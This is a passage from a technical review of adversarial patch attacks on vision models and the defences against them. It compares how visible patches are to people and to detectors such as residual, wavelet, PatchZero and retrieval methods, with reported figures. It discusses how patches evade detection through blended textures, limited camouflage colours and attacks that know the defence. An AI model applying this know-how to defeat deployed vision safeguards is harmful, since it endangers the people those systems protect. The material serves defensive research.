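A simpler explanation is the origin of the patches. All ten came from older convolutional networks. The two transformers were the least similar to these networks and the most accurate on clean images. Accuracy or training data may explain part of the difference, since the network trained on far more images lost only 6.4 points in Pintor's test. Separating these causes would require making patches on transformers and testing them on both kinds of network.

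The robot results show that vision transformers are not generally resistant to patches. OpenVLA's image encoders are vision transformers, and patches made with access to the model reduced its success rate almost to zero. The same patches also disabled a closely related model.

### Detectors that read one model

When a patch transfers, the detector usually reads a model that the attacker didn't use to make the patch. If the detector was trained on patches made for the model it reads, a patch made for another model may change different features. Labarbarie and colleagues showed that two attacks with the same objective can change different features even on a single network. The transfer experiments described here didn't test such a detector on patches from several source models.

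Transfer also weakens the argument that a patch must over-activate some features, because a transferred patch often fails to produce its target label. On ResNet-50, most of the extra errors were other labels. A detector that looks for over-activation could miss any errors that occurred because the patch covered part of the object.

An attacker can't check whether a patch will set off a detector attached to a model they can't access. For the patch to work undetected, its ability to fool the model and its ability to evade the detector would both have to transfer.

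A model's features can also reveal a patch that hardly affects the model's accuracy. The ten patches lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by only 2.4 points, compared with 32 for VGG-16. Yet a simple classifier on ViT features recognised familiar patches 97% of the time, and it did better on unfamiliar ones than the same classifier on VGG-16 features. A defender could therefore run the detector on a different model from the one it protects, but would have to run both models.

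## How visible patches are to people and to software

A patch that can fool a model can still fail if somebody notices it and takes it down, or if software finds it in the image first. Visibility involves three separate questions: whether people can see the patch, whether they find it suspicious, and whether software can find it in the pixels. The answers differ for a bright sticker, a patch that looks like a logo, and faint noise spread over the whole image.

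| | Can a person see it? | Would a person find it suspicious? | Can software find it in the pixels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright sticker with a strange pattern | Yes | Perhaps on a road sign, probably not on a lamp post covered in stickers | Usually, if the software measures local texture |
| Patch that looks like a logo on a shirt | Yes | Probably not | Sometimes, but real logos can have similar textures |
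| Faint noise over the whole image | Rarely | No | Often with a detector built for faint perturbations, rarely with one built for patches |

Whether a patch arouses suspicion depends as much on where it appears as on its pattern. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, point out that clothing can carry any pattern without making it much harder for people to recognise the wearer. A guard could look at such a patch and have no reason to act. Suspicion is the hardest of the three to measure, because asking people whether an image looks suspicious makes them suspicious.

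### Patches meant to look natural

Brown and colleagues didn't try to disguise their toaster sticker. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg also left the noise visible in their 2018 attack, LaVAN (short for "localized and visible adversarial noise"). They put the noise away from the main object, so its effect couldn't come from covering the object.

Later researchers tried to make patches less conspicuous. PS-GAN (2019) was designed to produce more realistic-looking patches, based on the observation that road signs often carry scrawls and stickers. In *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021) tried to make patches that match the surrounding picture, and asked people whether they could spot them.

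For the first part of the study, the researchers prepared 100 images, 50 with one of their own patches. The other 50 had a patch made by Brown's method or PS-GAN, or no patch. Each participant chose one of five sets of 20 images and marked every image that seemed to contain a synthetic patch. In the second part, participants compared four kinds of image and graded them from 1 (least natural) to 4 (most natural). The researchers collected 102 answer sheets for the first part and 103 for the second.

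| Image | Share marked as containing a patch | Average grade for looking natural |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 12.2% | 3.55 |
| Patch by Brown's method | 93.6% | 1.55 |
| PS-GAN patch | 89.9% | 1.91 |
| Blended patch by Bai and colleagues | 37.0% | 3.08 |

The first row shows that people looking for patches also report them where there are none, in this case on 12% of clean images. If participants who saw nothing guessed at that same rate on every kind of image, they noticed about 28% of the blended patches and 93% of Brown's. Bai and colleagues conclude that their patches are "nonobservable", which is too strong, because people marked them three times as often as clean images. However, the participants were searching for patches, and someone walking past a sign would probably notice fewer.

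The marks combine two of the three questions, because participants had to both see the patch and judge it synthetic. The grades come closer to measuring suspicion, but they only compare images with one another. A grade of 3.08 means the blended patches usually ranked second, behind the untouched image, not that they looked natural on their own.

Bai and colleagues also used saliency maps, in which a program estimates where people would look. The maps showed clear squares over the older patches and little over the blended ones. This agrees with people's answer sheets, but it is weaker evidence because the maps only simulate attention.

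A blended patch can look natural and still be a large perturbation when measured by the L-infinity norm. In a comparison of 15 images, PGD changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255, while the blended patches changed some values by about 200.

#### The cost in attack success

Matching a patch to its surroundings did not reduce its effect in the main comparison. The blended patches fooled Inception v3 on 99.6% of images, compared with 88.0% for PS-GAN, 56.9% for Brown's method and 48.3% for LaVAN.

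But Bai and colleagues trained a separate patch generator for each of the 100 images and put the patch where a network was most sensitive. The blended patches therefore lacked the reusability of a universal patch, a drawback that success rates don't measure. All four kinds of patch fooled GoogLeNet on 97% to 99.5% of images while covering less than 2% of the area. Because these rates were so close, something other than the pattern may have contributed, such as covering the most important part of the object. The comparison didn't include a noise patch to test this.

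The patches were less effective when printed. The researchers photographed five road signs from five angles and three distances, with and without a printed patch. The classifier's accuracy fell from 89.3% without a patch to 45.3% with one. They didn't repeat the human study with the printed patches.

### A small classifier finds most ordinary patches

Simple software can detect an ordinary patch. In *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 to tell 500 attacked photographs from their clean versions. The patches were made to fool object detectors, networks that find and name the things in a picture. On 1,000 new images, half of them clean, the classifier was right about 90% of the time.

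For six ordinary kinds of patch, each made against four object detectors, accuracy ranged from 75.0% to 97.2% and averaged 88.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. For small patches whose texture matched the photograph, accuracy was between 62.5% and 76.6%.

Patch size accounts for part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues enlarged each ordinary patch only until the attack worked, so patches against easily fooled object detectors stayed small. One kind of patch covered 18.6% of the target person's area on Faster R-CNN, where the classifier was 87.5% accurate, and 8.2% on YOLOv3, where it was 75.0% accurate.

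Texture also affected the classifier's accuracy. In a test on Faster R-CNN that kept the size and position the same, the classifier was 85.3% accurate on patches with unrestricted texture and 73.4% accurate on patches with matching texture. On SSD, another object detector, the figures were 88.8% and 76.6%. Matching the texture therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points in both cases, but left it well above chance. It also took the attacker more time, since each photograph needed its own patches and about six minutes of computing.

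The experiment measures only the third kind of visibility. Zhu and colleagues describe their patches as nearly imperceptible at first glance, but they didn't test this on people. They apparently trained a new classifier for each attack, so the 90% applies to patches like those each classifier was trained on. Kumar and Agarwal's simple classifiers lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar patches. Zhu and colleagues didn't test full-image perturbations or random noise.

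### Image residuals

ResNet-18 had to learn during training what patches look like. Other detectors use the fact that a patch changes only one region of the image, which may therefore stand out from its surroundings.

Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, smooth the image and keep what the smoothing removed. If g(x) is the smoothed image, the residual is

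R(x) = x − g(x)

A simplified version of g replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours. For gradually changing values of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54, the average is 0.52 and the middle pixel's residual is zero. For sharply alternating values of 1, 0 and 1, the average is 0.67 and the middle pixel's residual is −0.67. People can easily see a plain white square, but the residual inside it is zero because every value is 1 and the residual measures only fine detail.

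The actual detector uses a more refined smoothing method and passes the residual to a small neural network. Arvinte and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 images with patches measuring four to eight pixels a side. Within each patch, PGD could change each value by at most 8/255 or 16/255. Like Feinman and Ma, they added weak random noise to some clean images and still labelled them clean. The study used only local attacks, so it has no results for gradient-based perturbations of the whole image.

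#### Obvious to a person, ordinary to a detector

Arvinte and colleagues compared the residual detector with two others, LID and a confidence test, as they relaxed the limit on the patch's pixels. LID uses distances between neighbouring points and was trained on the same weak patches as the residual detector. The confidence test needs no training and flags an image when the classifier's confidence is low. The table gives AUROCs.

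| Limit on change inside the patch | Attack success | Confidence test | LID | Residual detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 15.9% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 16/255 | 25.6% | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 64/255 | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.9995 |
| None | 82.2% | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.9999 |

From top to bottom, the patch gets easier for a person to see, the residual detector improves, and the other two detectors get worse. To catch 95% of the unlimited patches, LID would have to flag 89% of clean images and the confidence test 93%, while the residual detector would flag almost none.

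The confidence test measures how sure the classifier is, not brightness or contrast, so it can miss a patch that people easily see. It works on a weak patch, which barely pushes the image into the wrong class and leaves the classifier unsure, but a strong patch makes the classifier sure of its wrong answer. In the last row the AUROC is below 0.5, which means that patched images tended to get more confident answers than clean ones. LID doesn't measure brightness or contrast either, and it did little better than guessing on stickers in the face test.

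The result shows that making a patch more obvious to people can make it harder for software to detect. It doesn't hold for every general detector, since some that Kaul and colleagues tested caught most large patches.

Very small patches were expected to be hard for the residual method to detect because they leave little residual. The residual network alone caught 60% of 300 successful one-pixel attacks. With an added confidence rule, the method missed only two.

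Attackers who knew the whole system did much better. With no limit on pixel values, their attacks succeeded undetected 32% of the time at a random position, and on 88% of images when they could choose the best of 40 positions.

### Labelling every pixel

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses a network trained to label each pixel as part of a patch or not. The system then paints over the pixels labelled as patch with an average colour and passes the image to the classifier.

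On aerial photographs with patches covering 9% of the area, PatchZero found 99.8% of the patch pixels, and 99.1% of the pixels it marked belonged to a patch. When the attacker also optimised against PatchZero, it still found 98.8% of the patch pixels. On clean images, it wrongly marked about five pixels in a million, an average of a third of a pixel per 65,536-pixel image. That average could come from one stray pixel in every third image or from a 330-pixel blob in one image out of a thousand, which would produce very different numbers of false alarms.

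On ImageNet, the classifier's accuracy was 81.6% on clean images and 14.4% on images with patches made by masked PGD, which is PGD restricted to a small region. Repainting the patches with PatchZero raised the second figure to 75.6%, or to 55.5% when the attacker took the defence into account. The paper shows one case in which PatchZero missed a patch because the patch's texture resembled the background. Its tests covered several patch attacks but no full-image perturbations or random noise.

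#### Does training on subtle patches help?

Xu and colleagues trained three versions of PatchZero, each on a different attack, and tested each version on all three attacks. The figures are classification accuracy after repainting.

| Trained on | Tested on masked PGD | Tested on masked AutoPGD | Tested on masked C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | 81.1% | 80.2% | 71.7% |
| Masked AutoPGD | 81.1% | 81.1% | 67.0% |
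| Masked C&W | 80.7% | 80.7% | 77.4% |

The detector trained on C&W did well on everything, and the other two did worse on C&W. The researchers think this is because C&W patches are subtler, while the other two attacks produce high pixel values and patterns that differ more from natural images. A detector that can find subtle patches should also find more distinct ones.

The gap is larger than it looks because C&W does less damage. Without any defence, the classifier was already right on about 50% of the images attacked with C&W, and a perfect mask would have raised this to 81%. Training on C&W recovered about 88% of that difference, training on PGD about 70%, and training on AutoPGD about 55%.

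The explanation works if both kinds of patch raise the same measurement. Suppose clean pixels score 0, subtle patches 2 and distinct patches 6, and training sets the threshold halfway between the clean and patched scores. A detector trained on subtle patches then has a threshold of 1 and catches both kinds, while one trained on distinct patches has a threshold of 3 and misses the subtle ones.

Training a detector on weak patches helps it catch strong ones only if the quantity it measures keeps rising as the patch gets stronger. Arvinte and colleagues found that their residual detector, trained on weak patches, did even better on strong ones, as expected. LID did worse on strong patches after training on the same weak ones.

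Pixel values also can't fully explain PatchZero's result. In the main ImageNet tests, masked PGD could change pixels over their full range, while masked AutoPGD could change them by only 0.3 of that range. If the same limits applied here, training on AutoPGD's patches should have prepared PatchZero better for C&W than training on PGD's, but it prepared it worse, so the form of the pattern must matter as well as its strength. The result also doesn't suggest that PatchZero could detect faint noise over a whole image, because every training attack was confined to a region.

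### Entropy and spatial frequency

A detector can also look for patches without learning from examples. Jedi, a defence that Zhang and colleagues tested for comparison, looks for areas with high entropy in their pixel values. Many patches score high because they contain a jumble of colours, but gravel and foliage can score high too.

The wavelet method that Zhang and colleagues developed measures how sharply brightness changes at several scales. It converts the image to grey and takes two-by-two blocks of pixels, with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. For each block it computes three differences:

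- top against bottom, (a + b − c − d)/2;
- left against right, (a − b + c − d)/2;
- one diagonal against the other, (a − b − c + d)/2.

The strength F of the block is the square root of the sum of their squares. A block of any single colour has a strength of 0, and a black-and-white chequerboard has a strength of 1. The method averages F over neighbouring blocks and blurs the area if the average exceeds 0.17. It then repeats this with the image at half and then a quarter of its original resolution to find coarser patterns.

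#### Why faint noise escapes

If a perturbation changes each pixel by at most ε, it can change F by at most 2ε. At the common limit of 8/255 that is 0.063, well below the threshold of 0.17. At each coarser scale, the possible change and the threshold both double, so the comparison stays the same. On a plain background, a perturbation would need an ε of more than 0.085, or about 22 levels out of 255, to set off the method at all. (On a textured background it could push a block that was already close to the threshold over it.)

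By design, the wavelet method is well suited to patches but can barely detect faint noise, the reverse of the LID result. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar bound, so they combine the method with an object detector made resistant to faint perturbations by adversarial training.

They tested the combination on patches, patterns that cover a person's clothing, and two attacks that add a faint perturbation computed for each image. The scores are average precision, in per cent, for finding people. Each attacker knew about the defence.

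| Attack | Adversarial training alone | With entropy masking | With wavelet masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 91.2 | 96.1 |
| Patch on a board | 55.5 | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| Patch on a T-shirt | 9.6 | 30.2 | 62.0 |
| Pattern over all clothing | 29.1 | 28.6 | 70.1 |
| Camouflage clothing | 39.6 | 40.7 | 54.6 |
| Faint perturbation (NumbOD) | 93.3 | 91.6 | 93.2 |
| Faint perturbation (LGP) | 94.4 | 92.4 | 94.7 |

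Entropy masking helps against patches but not against patterned clothing, and it lowers the score on clean images by nearly five points, perhaps because it also covers busy areas that are not part of an attack. Wavelet masking helps against all four visible attacks, but it changes the score by no more than 0.3 points on the two faint attacks, so the protection against those comes from adversarial training.

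None of the six attacks was random noise. Weak noise should stay under the wavelet threshold for the same reason a faint attack does. Heavy noise would exceed it everywhere, so the method would blur the whole image.

The camouflage pattern in the table uses only four camouflage colours so that it looks like ordinary clothing. This also limits the differences in brightness that the wavelet method measures, and wavelet masking scored lower on this pattern than on any other visible attack. The limited colours that make the pattern less suspicious to people probably also make it harder for software to find.

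These scores measure how many people the object detector still finds, not how often the masks are right. Zhang and colleagues say that wrongly masking a bold T-shirt pattern matters little, because the object detector can still recognise the person. But in a system that calls a guard whenever it finds a patch, each of these mistakes would cause a false alarm.

### Looking up known patches

A general vision-language model, which answers questions about images, may not notice a patch as people do. In *Don't Lag, RAG*, Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025) tested this on 400 ImageNet photographs, half of them with a patch. When they told the model only that attackers put patches on images and asked whether each image was attacked, its accuracy was 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

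The method gives the model examples. It divides the image into a grid and uses an encoder such as CLIP to turn each cell into a list of numbers. It then compares these lists with those of known patches in a database, using cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. If a cell's similarity to a stored patch reaches 0.77, the system shows the model the closest patches and some attacked images, then asks again. Accuracy rose to 98% with Gemini 2.0 and 95% with the best open model. Asking the model to look for irregular regions before answering gave 91%, so the full set of examples wasn't needed for much of the improvement. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help.

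Kazoom and colleagues also report scores of up to 97.9% on APRICOT, a collection of 873 photographs of printed patches. Every photograph contains a patch, so a system that always answered "yes" would score 100%, and the results don't measure false alarms.

The method relies on the database being representative of the patches used in attacks. It failed on a patch that matched a noisy background. The researchers tested the method only on patches, not on faint gradient-based perturbations or random noise, neither of which would resemble anything in the database.

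### Do combined detectors solve the problem?

If one detector finds patches and another finds faint perturbations, an operator could run both and raise an alarm whenever either one detects an attack. This would cover both kinds of attack, but the operator would also get the false alarms from both detectors.

Suppose one detector is built for patches and another for faint perturbations. Each catches 95% of the attacks it was built for and flags 5% of all other images, and their mistakes are independent. Of 10,000 images, five contain a patch, five contain a faint perturbation and 9,990 are clean. The patch detector alone catches about five of the ten attacks and raises about 500 false alarms. Together, the two detectors catch nine or ten attacks, but they flag 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of the clean images, about 974 false alarms. With five such detectors, the false alarm rate would be 22.6%.

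The operator could instead keep the total false-alarm rate at 5% by making both detectors stricter, so that each flags only 2.5% of clean images. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, each detector's recall drops from 95% to about 91%, or to about 83% with five detectors. Two good detectors are therefore worth combining, but each addition makes the others less sensitive.

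Requiring both detectors to fire would nearly eliminate false alarms, leaving about 25. But the detector for faint perturbations flags only 5% of patches, so the pair would catch fewer than that.

Real detectors' mistakes aren't independent. If the same busy photographs set off both detectors, the combined false positive rate is closer to 5% than to 10%. The rate can also be higher than in the example, as it was with the residual detector's confidence rule. Arvinte and colleagues flag an image if the residual network fires or if the classifier's top two scores are too close together. With the usual margin, the system caught the patch at every position tried for only 8% of the images. A wider margin raised this to about half, but it raised the false positive rate to 17%.

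Combining detectors helps only when they miss different attacks. PatchZero and the retrieval method work quite differently, yet both missed patches that resembled the background, so running them together could add false alarms without catching these patches.
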